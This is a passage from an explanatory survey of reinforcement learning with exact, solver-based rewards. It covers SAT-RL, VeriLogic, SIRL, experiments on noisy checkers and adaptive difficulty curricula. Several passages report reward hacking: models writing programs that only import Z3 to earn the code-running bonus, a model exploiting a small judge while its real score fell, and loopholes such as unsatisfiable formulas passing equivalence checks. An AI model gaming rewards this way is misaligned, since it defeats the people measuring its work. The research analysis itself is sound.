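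Partial credit can also reward a skill other than the intended one. In the counting task, an answer off by 1% earns about 0.90, so a model could get most of the reward by learning to estimate. Zeng and colleagues did not compare these formulas with all-or-nothing scoring, so the effect of the formulas on learning is unclear.

Distance from the optimum makes more sense as a reward when an almost optimal solution is useful. The minimum of x² − 4x is −4, at x = 2. If the simple guess is x = 0, an answer of 1 achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement and earns 0.24, while an answer of 1.9 earns 0.99. But the checker should measure this distance only for solutions that satisfy the constraints. For the tire company, a claim of 25 trips is closer to the optimum than a valid plan with 28, but no valid plan can use only 25 trips.

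Format bonuses teach the model to produce answers that the checker can read. Lu and colleagues give 0.1 for including the tags that run code, 0.2 for a readable final program and 1 for the right result. Penalties for unreadable answers serve the same purpose. If three attempts at a Sudoku are readable but wrong and a fourth is unreadable, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Each readable wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces it. This is useful early on, when the model still has to learn the format. Once every attempt earns the same bonus, the bonus raises each reward and the group's mean equally, so it no longer has any effect.

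Singla and colleagues instead multiply the rest of the reward by 1 if the problem is readable, has a solution and passes several other tests, and by 0 otherwise. A malformed problem therefore can't earn reward for its other qualities.

A reward can also discourage guessing. In *SAT-RL*, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns slightly less than −1. Guessing on a yes-or-no question therefore earns slightly less than 0 on average, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

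### Rewarding a correct translation into logic

*SAT-RL*, by Jialiang Sun and Kuldeep Meel of the University of Toronto, trains a model to translate a puzzle into a solver's language, run the solver and report the result. The reward depends on the translation as well as the answer.

The puzzles come from a dataset called SAT-Bench. Its generator samples a logical formula, and a language model turns each part into a condition in a story. In one puzzle, three scientists run experiments. Let a, b and c mean that particular experiments by Anna, Ben and Clara succeed. The four conditions are:

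c or not a

c or not b

not c or not b

c or b

The question is whether all four conditions can be true together. In the published example, the model gives the solver Z3 only the last three. Z3 finds that those three can be true together, and the model correctly answers "yes".

The dataset includes the original formula and a list that matches its variables to the story, so the checker can use Z3 to search for a case in which either the original or the model's formula is true and the other is false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. Here, the second and fourth conditions force c to be true, which makes the first condition true. The model's formula is therefore equivalent to the original even without the first condition, and the model gets full reward.

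Equivalence earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer. The model gets another 0.1 for a readable answer and 0.1 if its last program runs and uses the required solver. The training system picks that solver at random from five for each puzzle.

The equivalence test is much weaker when a puzzle has no solution. All unsatisfiable formulas are logically equivalent, so "a and not a" would pass as a translation of any such puzzle.

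Training starts with 1,260 worked examples of solver programs. Reinforcement learning then uses 1,575 SAT-Bench puzzles, with eight attempts at each. The baseline, ReTool, can also run code, but its reward covers only the format, the answer and whether the code runs. The table shows accuracy on 525 test puzzles. For the trained models, this is the average of three training runs.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
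|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8% | 14.1% |
| ReTool | 69.1% | 83.5% |
| *SAT-RL* after worked examples | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| *SAT-RL* after reinforcement learning | 85.4% | 97.2% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.0% on the same test. The comparison with ReTool changes several things at once, so experiments that removed one component at a time are more informative. Without the equivalence reward, the 9B model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%, and the share of its formulas that matched the original fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. Some of its programs only imported Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 reward for running code. Without the worked examples, accuracy was only 54.9%, close to guessing. Without the random choice of solver, accuracy barely changed, but the model used Z3 for more than 99% of its calls.

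The 9B model also improved from 33.9% to 59.9% on a separate collection of 1,901 puzzles, where ReTool scored 47.9%. However, the collection includes Sudoku and magic squares, which also appear in the worked examples.

### Checking the reasoning in Lean

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards parts of the reasoning separately. Each problem gives some premises and a statement, and the model must decide whether the statement is true, false or unknown. Before giving its final answer, it must make three arguments: that the statement follows from the premises, that its negation follows, and that neither does. The first two arguments can include a formal proof, which Lean checks.

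In one example, the premises imply that Elian is experienced and state that he is sophisticated. They also state that if he is experienced, he cannot be both sophisticated and lacking in refinement, so he does not lack refinement. He either lacks refinement or has good taste, so he must have good taste. He cannot have both good and bad taste, so the statement "Elian has bad taste" is false. The Lean proof follows the same steps.

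The response as a whole earns reward for its format and final answer. Each case also earns its own reward for reaching the right verdict and for being consistent with its proof and the final answer. The first two cases earn more if Lean accepts their proofs. If the model's case for a true statement reaches the right verdict but gives a faulty proof, that case gets credit only for the verdict. The algorithm compares each case with the same case in the other attempts and applies the resulting advantage only to that case's text.

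Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 5,976 problems from six datasets, with eight attempts per problem, and tested them on 1,700 more. The results for Qwen3-8B show where the improvement came from:

| Setup | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, original problems | 80.70% |
| Untrained, problems with a Lean translation | 90.00% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.94% |
| GRPO with rewards for the final answer and format | 92.70% |
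| GRPO with added rewards for each case | 93.67% |
| The same, with proof repairs during the test | 96.53% |

Providing a Lean translation helped more than any kind of training. Training with random rewards produced most of the gain that ordinary GRPO did, and the remaining difference of 0.76 points could be chance on a test of this size. Separate rewards for each case added about one point. VeriLogic beat an earlier method, LogicReward, which scored 94.70%, only when the model could use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs up to three times.

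Applying each reward to the right part of the text mattered. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues swapped the rewards for the first two cases, accuracy fell to 72.75%.

The full system improved weaker models more. Qwen3-4B rose from 76.70% to 90.44%, compared with 81.03% for ordinary GRPO, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 56.50% to 67.39%, compared with 61.06%. These figures also reflect repairs made during the test.

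Lean cannot confirm the answer "unknown", because a failed proof attempt does not show that no proof exists. The reward for that answer therefore depends on the dataset's label. Problems with the answer "true" or "false" entered the dataset only if Lean had already accepted a proof, which excludes any that were too hard for the AI tools that helped build the dataset.

### Training models to write optimization programs

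The tire problem is easy to solve once someone has written it as variables, constraints and an objective. *Solver-Informed RL*, or SIRL, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to formulate problems this way and to write the code for Gurobi, a commercial solver. The model earns 0.5 points for using the required format, 1 for code that runs, and 2 for a result within 0.01 of the reference. A program in the required format that runs but solves the wrong problem still earns 1.5 of the 3.5 points.

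A second training stage adds a point for correct answers that use more advanced techniques, such as yes-or-no variables or nonlinear formulas. Using this bonus from the start raised accuracy from 26.9% to 31.1% on OptMATH, a difficult test set, but lowered it from 96.7% to 92.2% on the easier, mostly linear problems of NL4OPT. Using the two stages in sequence gave 29.0% on OptMATH and 96.3% on NL4OPT.

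The solver computes the optimum of whatever program it receives, so a reference answer can be wrong if the program misstates the problem. Chen, Xia and colleagues started from 686 textbook cases and had a language model write new problems. The model then attempted each problem in ten slightly different roles, such as "seasoned operations research scientist". They picked the answer by a vote based on how many attempts agreed on the optimum, on whether to maximize or minimize, and on the number of variables of certain types. After removing easy problems, they trained on 10,000 of the rest.

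When tested on problems with known answers, this vote, using a 32-billion-parameter model, was right 86.0% of the time on one easy test set but only 34% to 39% of the time on the three hardest. If the training labels were equally unreliable on hard problems, many correct programs would have earned no accuracy reward.

The trained model averaged 62.1% on five test sets, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model of its size and 61.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Chen, Xia and colleagues had corrected errors in the test sets, while the other models' figures came from earlier papers.

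Lu and colleagues later tested the same model on eight benchmarks. It scored 66.84% when it could use Gurobi but only 36.81% when it had to use Pyomo, a different modeling library. Much of what it had learned evidently depended on Gurobi's interface.

In *PEARL*, the model can run code up to seven times and revise it before giving a final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69.71% on the benchmarks, compared with 36.32% for the untrained model with the same tools. When Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each method on the same problems, *PEARL* reached 67.86% and SIRL 57.22%. Training mostly reduced crashes and format errors, so programs that ran but returned the wrong optimum made up a larger share of the remaining failures.

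### The solver checks only the formal problem

A program can also return the right optimum for the wrong problem. Suppose a model omits the tire company's $22,000 budget. The optimum is still 26 trips, so the program earns full reward, but the solver may return 13 trips by plane and 13 by truck, which would cost $22,100. If the model instead omits the limit on plane trips, the optimum drops to 20 and the checker rejects the program.

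Lu and colleagues acknowledge that matching the optimum is "not a certificate of semantic correctness". Testing each program with several sets of numbers would catch more errors. With a budget of $21,000, for example, the delivery is impossible, but the program that omits the budget would still return 26. SIRL and *PEARL* compare only one value per problem.

*SAT-RL* checks the whole formula, but a language model wrote the English version of its puzzles. If that model mistranslated "c or not b" as a sentence meaning "c or b", the checker would reward the original formula and penalize a faithful translation of the sentence. In VeriLogic, Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that those premises match the English ones.

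## What an exact reward changes in training

An exact checker has advantages over a human rater or a language-model judge. It gives the same answer the same score throughout training, each check costs little, and anyone can repeat it. How much these advantages matter depends on how much harm a less reliable reward would do. Researchers have tested this by deliberately corrupting some of the scores from accurate checkers. Most of these experiments used math or code problems instead of generated puzzles, and most of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

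### Cost, drift and reproducibility

Exact checkers save training time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a math experiment in which adding a language model to a rule-based checker raised accuracy by 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. A program that checks Sudoku grids adds almost no time beyond that needed to generate the attempts.

Drift is a more serious problem for judges. Even a judge with frozen weights can become less accurate during training, because the answers it judges change. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a language-model checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. An exact checker rejects a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit no matter which model wrote it.

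Reproducible scores do not make training runs reproducible. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Two runs with the same settings and deterministic checker but different random seeds ended at 47.0% and 50.3% accuracy. In a harder setup, where the prompt contained only the question, one run reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. Early in those runs, each training step averaged 0.6 correct answers in 256 attempts, so chance largely determined what the model learned from.

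### How random errors slow learning

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A checker's errors are random if it rejects one correct answer in ten by chance, but not if it rejects correct answers written as fractions.

Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the wrong answers (false positives) and rejects a share b of the right ones (false negatives). A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

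J = 1 − a − b

which statisticians call Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this difference does under GRPO. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, rescales it. On average, a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's by

gap = J ÷ σ

If a share p of the attempts is wrong, a share q = (1 − p)(1 − b) + pa earns reward, and σ is √(q(1 − q)). With a perfect checker and half the attempts wrong, q and σ are both 0.5, and the gap is 2.0. If the checker instead accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of right ones (b = 0.2), J is 0.7, q is 0.45, and σ is about 0.497. The gap falls to about 1.41, so each update favors right answers about 70% as strongly as with a perfect checker.

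If J is positive, right answers earn more than wrong ones on average, and accuracy rises. If J is negative, wrong answers earn more, and accuracy falls. If J is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, as with a coin flip or a checker that accepts everything.

In Rad and colleagues' equations, training with random checker errors reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect checker, only more slowly, as long as J is above zero. They estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps.

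The slowdown also depends on how often the model is right. The table applies their formula to a perfect checker and to three imperfect ones that each have a J of 0.7.

| Share of attempts that are wrong | Perfect checker | 10% false positives, 20% false negatives | 30% false positives only | 30% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 1.48 | 3.81 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
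| 5% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 3.81 | 1.48 |

False positives do more damage when most attempts are wrong, because mistaken rewards outnumber deserved ones, and false negatives do more damage when most attempts are right. False negatives also slow progress late in training. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so ten times as much training cuts it a hundredfold. With any false negatives, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same extra training cuts it only tenfold.

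The prediction of equal final accuracy assumes that training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With such a penalty, the model settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the model settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training does not close the gap.

### Experiments on code and word problems

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts at each and no drift penalty. They checked each program with unit tests, then randomly flipped some of the rewards. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs after two passes through the data.

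| False positives | False negatives | J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory, and a J only slightly below zero destroyed almost all of the model's ability. But the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the results do not show whether they would have caught up.

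*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tested whether more computation can make up for a noisy checker. It trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and increased the number of attempts per problem. The extra attempts helped less and less, and the noisy runs did not catch up. This is evidence that more computation does not make up for a poor checker, though making more attempts at each step is not the same as training for more steps.

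The two experiments differ on which errors are worse. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues got lower accuracy with false positives than with false negatives, while in the GSM8K experiments false negatives reduced accuracy faster. The gap formula may explain this. The coding model was wrong at least 79% of the time, and false positives should do the most harm when a model is usually wrong. The GSM8K problems were probably easier for the models trained on them, which would make false negatives more harmful.

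In Hou's experiments on GSM8K, flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts made no measurable difference. The untrained model solved 18.3% of the test problems. After 80 training steps, the run with the accurate checker reached 44.4%, and two runs with 10% of the verdicts flipped reached 42.1% and 45.9%. With 30% flipped, two runs had achieved 61% and 83% of the accurate-checker run's improvement after 60 steps, measured on a separate set of problems.

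Hou argues that GRPO's normalization and the Adam optimizer together cancel the reduction in the reward's scale. Normalization alone cannot do this. If half the attempts are right, flipping 10% of verdicts leaves the standard deviation at 0.5, so the gap between the average normalized rewards of right and wrong attempts falls from 2.0 to 1.6. Adam is the more likely reason because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If all the gradients shrink by the same factor, the steps stay about the same size.

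Random errors do far more harm when the checker picks a single answer than when it provides rewards for training. Hou had the untrained model write 32 answers to each question and used the checker to choose one. Accuracy was 77.2% with the accurate checker and 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped. One mistaken acceptance can decide which answer the checker picks, whereas training averages over thousands of attempts.

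### Why the model matters as much as the noise

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that training tolerated a large share of wrong rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with PPO and four attempts per problem, and reversed the rewards of all four attempts for a randomly chosen share of the problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model's accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards reversed for 40% of the problems. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

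With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero when 30% of questions were flipped, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the large difference from the Qwen results to the reasoning ability that the Qwen models had before training.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using up to 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "therefore", without checking its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, less than 6 points below the peak with correct rewards. It later declined because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for an answer. Most of the peak improvement therefore came from encouraging a style of reasoning that the model already had. Because correctness matters so little on this task, it is a weak test of how much harm reward errors do.

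Gupta and Joshi describe an even more extreme case, in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. In the VeriLogic experiment, random rewards also produced most of the gain that ordinary training did. Researchers disagree about the cause. One possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

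Newly generated problems avoid this difficulty, because the model cannot have memorized their answers. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on arithmetic problems from Reasoning Gym, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They made the checker randomly accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, at rates of 20% and 50%. These errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy in most cases. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, in which OLMo3-7B's final accuracy was lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

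The training setup also matters. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) presents a method that estimates how often the reward is wrong and adjusts the updates accordingly. According to Gupta and Joshi, randomly flipping the reward without this correction lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in the paper's experiments, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and no clipping of large updates. In a short test, restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points, so the noise did not cause the entire drop.

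### Flipping whole groups or single attempts

Two checkers with the same error rate can have different effects if their errors are distributed differently. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests and a group of 16 attempts. In their main experiment, they chose a random share of the groups and flipped the test results of all 16 attempts in each. The table shows Qwen3 8B's best average score on 90 held-out problems. The score is mainly the share of tests passed, and the untrained model scored 48.7%.

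| Share of groups flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

The model improved even at 50% because Plesner and colleagues left intact the part of the reward that penalizes responses without a code block. With only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting, the small differences are uncertain. The effect of flipping 20% of groups, averaged over two fixed points late in training, could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

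Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. In the Countdown example, the correct attempt would get −1.73 instead of +1.73, and each wrong one +0.58 instead of −0.58. If this happens to 10% of groups, each attempt's advantage averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times its true value. The relative sizes of the advantages stay the same, and the average update still favors the right answer.

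Flipping single attempts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 86.4% with single flips and about 89% with group flips. For GLM4 9B, the scores were 86.6% and 90.0%. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and chose to flip whole groups because they believed that single flips would only slow learning. Each model had only one or two runs with single flips, but single flips gave the lower score in both models.

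Groups with identical rewards offer a likely explanation. If all 16 attempts are correct, flipping the whole group's rewards leaves them equal, so the group has no effect on training. If each attempt instead has a 10% chance of a flip, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets the wrong reward. If exactly one does, its advantage is −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, so training pushes strongly against a correct answer. These pushes fall on random attempts and tend to cancel out over time, but they add noise to the updates. They also become more frequent as the model improves and more groups are entirely correct. An exact checker gives all 16 attempts the same reward, so it doesn't add this noise.

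### Errors that a model can learn

When reward errors are random, removing them mostly makes training faster and more stable. Training cannot make random false positives more frequent, because no choice of words makes them more likely. An exact reward may help more by removing systematic errors, which depend on features of the response that the model can control. When Egashira and colleagues introduced such an error by rewarding any response that contained the word "python", accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

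A J measured before training is unreliable for such errors, because they can be rare at first and become common once the model learns to trigger them. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers.

A language-model judge may make errors of this kind without anyone introducing them deliberately. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with judges that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The latter score was lower than the one it reached with real tests and 40% of the groups flipped at random. With the smaller judge, the score then fell to 65.2% by the end of training, while the reward from that judge continued to rise. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct test results,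 but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. They did only one run with each judge, and the experiment does not show which mistakes the model exploited.

An exact checker can still reward wrong answers if it tests something slightly different from the intended task. A deterministic checker rewards the same wrong answers every time, which makes them easier for the model to learn.

### When every attempt gets the same reward

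A perfect checker teaches the model nothing about a problem if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. For a success rate s and a group of G attempts, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

1 − sᴳ − (1 − s)ᴳ

In Hou's experiments, OLMo-2 solved 0.08% of the problems when the prompt described the answer format but gave no examples. At that rate, all attempts would fail in 99.4% of groups of eight. A run of 200 steps would generate 6,400 groups, and only the 40 or so with a correct answer would affect training. Larger groups would not be more efficient. With 64 attempts per group, about 5% of groups would contain a correct answer, but this eightfold increase would require eight times as many attempts.

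The low success rate was partly a problem with the prompt. The model used the right format in 62.6% of its responses but often filled it with repeated text or fragments of web code. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised its success rate to 18.3%. At that rate, the formula gives useful groups 80% of the time if all problems are equally hard. Some problems were much easier than others, so between 44% and 72% of the attempts belonged to useful groups at the start of two runs. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, learning with a perfect checker is fastest when half the attempts are right, which is one reason to adjust the difficulty of generated problems during training.

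A pass-or-fail reward can make a correct answer more likely only after the model has produced one. Even if the environment stores the full solution, the reward shows only whether an attempt passed, so a model that always fails learns nothing from the stored solution. Partial credit and worked examples can give such a model some guidance, but making the pass-or-fail check more accurate doesn't help.

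In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a model that starts with no chance of solving a problem never gains one. Real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the practical limit is the number of attempts. If one attempt in a million is correct, a group of 16 attempts at a problem would include a correct answer about once in 62,500 groups. Practice on easier problems might raise those odds, but the theory treats each problem separately and so leaves this out. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning of this kind adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

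Exact rewards can also reduce the variety of correct solutions. Suppose 60% of a model's correct attempts use one method and 40% use another. Both methods earn the same reward per correct attempt, but the more common one is reinforced more often. Rad and colleagues predict that the initially more common method will eventually replace the other completely. A better checker does not prevent this, because both methods are correct. In their equations, a higher J makes it happen faster.

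## Setting the difficulty of generated problems

A group of attempts at a problem affects training only if their rewards differ, so the difficulty of the problems determines how much of the computation is useful. Zeng and colleagues call the share of problems with differing rewards the effective prompt ratio. If rewards are pass-or-fail, all problems are equally hard, and each gets 16 attempts, the ratio is almost 100% at a success rate of 50%, 56% at 5%, and 15% at 1% or 99%.

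Each update in their training runs uses 128 problems on which the model's attempts earn unequal rewards. If the ratio of such problems is 50%, the model has to try about 256 problems to find 128. At 10%, it has to try about 1,280, which takes about 20,480 attempts at 16 per problem. A fixed difficulty setting rarely keeps the ratio high for long, because problems that suit the model early in training become too easy later.

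### Raising the level as the model improves

RLVE, proposed by Zeng and colleagues, adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately. They designed the difficulty levels so that a model that can solve problems at one level should also be able to solve those at lower levels. For example, a model that can sort six numbers can also sort five.

The algorithm keeps a range of levels for each environment:

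1. The range starts with level 0 alone.
2. For each new problem, the program picks an environment at random, then a level at random from that environment's range.
3. It counts all attempts and correct attempts at the top level of the range.
4. After each update to the model, it looks for environments with enough attempts at the top level. The default minimum is eight problems' worth, or 128 attempts.
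5. If at least 90% of those attempts were correct, the top level rises by one. If the range now has more than four levels, the lowest one drops out.
6. Whether or not the level rose, both counts return to zero.

The following trace of one environment uses invented numbers.

| Check | Range | Attempts at top level | Correct | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 128 | 96 (75%) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 128 | 118 (92%) | 0–1 |
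| 3 | 0–1 | 144 | 131 (91%) | 0–2 |
| 4 | 0–2 | 128 | 102 (80%) | 0–2 |
| 5 | 0–2 | 128 | 117 (91%) | 0–3 |
| 6 | 0–3 | 128 | 120 (94%) | 1–4 |

A level is still useful when the model passes it. At a success rate of 90%, about 81% of groups contain at least one wrong answer, so it makes sense to keep recent levels in the range. The range has no maximum and never moves down, even if the model gets worse at the task.

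Checker errors can also distort the difficulty. If a checker rejects more than one in ten correct answers, even a perfect model will rarely reach 90%, and the environment may never leave level 0. If it accepts wrong answers, the level can rise even though the model has not learned the task.

Difficulty levels rise slowly when a model trains on many environments at once. Zeng and colleagues draw 384 problems at a time, an average of 1.5 for each of 256 environments. An environment with four levels in its range therefore needs about 21 draws to collect eight problems at the top level.

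### Adaptive and fixed ranges

To test the method, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on sorting and, separately, on multiplication. They compared the adaptive range with three fixed ranges: levels 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100. One test used 4,000 new problems of the same kind from levels 0 to 19, and another used 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments.

With levels 0–1, the model mastered every problem the environment could produce. The effective prompt ratio fell to zero and learning stopped, a problem called early saturation. The wider ranges kept the ratio above zero but well below that of the adaptive range, and learning was less efficient. On the same-task test, the adaptive range did as well as or better than the 0–20 range, even though the test's levels matched the 0–20 range.

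The 0–100 range was a weak baseline, at least for sorting, because the longest sorted arrays could not fit within the model's limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt. Array length grows roughly as 3 × 1.1ᵈ, where d is the level, so an array has three numbers at level 0, about 20 at level 20 and about 41,000 at level 100.

Zeng and colleagues also trained four models, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion, on 256 environments at once. The top difficulty levels reached in 400 steps ran from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0–20 covers all of these levels, but it gave lower accuracy on the held-out environments for all four models.

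This result mainly shows the harm of using a range that is much too wide. In an environment where the model had only reached level 2, 18 of the 21 fixed levels were beyond it. The held-out problems came only from levels 0 to 4, so a fixed range of 0–4 would have been a tougher comparison. The practical argument for adaptive difficulty is stronger. Level 5 is a different difficulty in every environment, and nobody could choose 256 suitable ranges by hand before training.

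### Two simpler curricula

Stojanovski and colleagues tested a simpler rule on the task of spelling words backward. Training began with three-letter words, and the words got longer whenever Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored above 70% over 20 steps. For comparison, they trained the same model on words of all lengths from the start. The model trained with the curriculum learned faster and did better on 500 held-out examples, even on the longest words. The experiment covers only one small model and one task, in which length is an unusually good measure of difficulty.

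*SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SAT problems. The model receives a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", and must find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy every clause. The generator starts from a solution, so every problem has at least one.

At the start of each stage, the model attempts 40 validation problems. If its success rate reaches a threshold, the number of clauses rises. Otherwise, the model trains on 250 new problems and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The threshold was 50% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 75% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

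The 7B model started with SAT problems of 13 clauses over five variables and moved up to 15 clauses. Its success rate on 13-clause problems rose from 53.9% to 89.5%. On ten harder types of SAT problem that it had not trained on, its average success rate rose from 15.4% to 38.1%.

Liu and colleagues then varied the order of training. The table shows the 7B model's average score on outside tests of math, science and coding.

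| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7 |
| 500 with 13 clauses | 62.8 |
| 1,000 with 13 clauses | 62.5 |
| 500 with 15 clauses | 53.5 |
| 500 of each, mixed | 61.7 |
| 500 with 13 clauses, then 500 with 15 | 63.4 |

Going from easy to hard gave the best score, but most of the differences are small enough to be chance. The large drop after training only on 15 clauses is harder to explain. A shortage of unequal rewards was not the cause, because the model already solved 39.3% of these problems before training, so about 98% of groups of eight attempts should have contained both right and wrong answers. The table gives only one result for each setup, so the drop may be due to a bad run.

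The 1.5B model could pass the first level of its curriculum by learning the answer format and guessing. Problems at that level had five clauses of three variables each, and each clause fails for only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values. Random values therefore satisfy all five clauses about 51% of the time, slightly above the 50% threshold for passing.

### Why larger problems are not always harder

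Most of these levels stand for size, such as longer arrays, longer words or more clauses. Size is easy to control, but it can be a poor measure of difficulty. Random 3-SAT, in which a program picks clauses of three variables at random, is the standard example. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) describes three regions, set by the number of clauses per variable. When there are few, many assignments work and a solver soon finds one, and when there are many, the solver soon runs into contradictions. The hard problems lie between these regions, near 4.27 clauses per variable. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) explains that a random formula at this point is equally likely to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

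*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) measured this peak by running the solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables. The median number of times MiniSat guessed a variable's value was highest near 4.26 clauses per variable, or about 320 clauses. MiniSat needed fewer guesses to solve longer formulas with 5.5 clauses per variable, or about 413 clauses.

Problems of the same size can also differ in difficulty. Singla and colleagues compared designs for a packing problem with 168 variables. The solver SCIP had to split 9 of 12 problems into cases when there were 42 items and four containers, but only 1 of 12 when there were 28 items and six containers.

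Solver effort captures these differences, but a language model does not work like a solver. Zhang and colleagues asked models to solve formulas on both sides of the peak and report how many guesses they made. The reported numbers did not peak near 4.26, but this is weak evidence because a model's report may not match what it did. Accuracy is stronger evidence. It dropped sharply as the number of variables grew and was particularly low with more than 25.

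Liu and colleagues argue that the solver's peak says little about difficulty for language models and propose a formula instead:

D = log₂ k + 2 log₂ l − n + k/n

Here k is the number of variables, l the number of clauses, and n the number of variables in each clause. In a linear fit, D explained 72% of the variation in the untrained 7B model's results across difficulty levels, but only 50% after training. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the trained model's high scores on easy problems.

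Results on two of their problem types suggest another reason. A problem with seven variables and 20 clauses of three variables has a D of 10.8, and the trained model solved 64.6% of these. With seven variables and 40 clauses of six, D is only 8.6, but the model solved only 36.4%. Random values would satisfy about half of the problems with longer clauses and fewer than a tenth of the others, so the problems with longer clauses need almost no search. But they contain 240 variable mentions instead of 60. Keeping track of a long text was apparently harder for this model than searching.

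Search depth, another possible measure, counts the steps in the shortest solution or in a solver's chain of deductions. The Minesweeper generator's limit of six to eight turns is one example. Depth can separate problems of equal size, such as sliding puzzles on the same 3×3 board, which need from 0 to 31 moves. However, it does not reflect the number of choices at each step. For example, a maze with a single winding corridor may take 50 moves but require no decisions.

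The model's own success rate is the most direct measure of difficulty for training, but estimating it takes many attempts, and it differs between models. When Stojanovski and colleagues switched geometry tasks from easy to hard settings, performance fell by 33.1% for o3-mini and 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

Success rates also include lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to call every formula satisfiable. At 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly all formulas are satisfiable, this habit produces a high success rate, so an adaptive curriculum would move on to harder problems. To correct for this, they test models on pairs of almost identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and give credit only if both answers are right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

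### Rewarding a generator for solver effort

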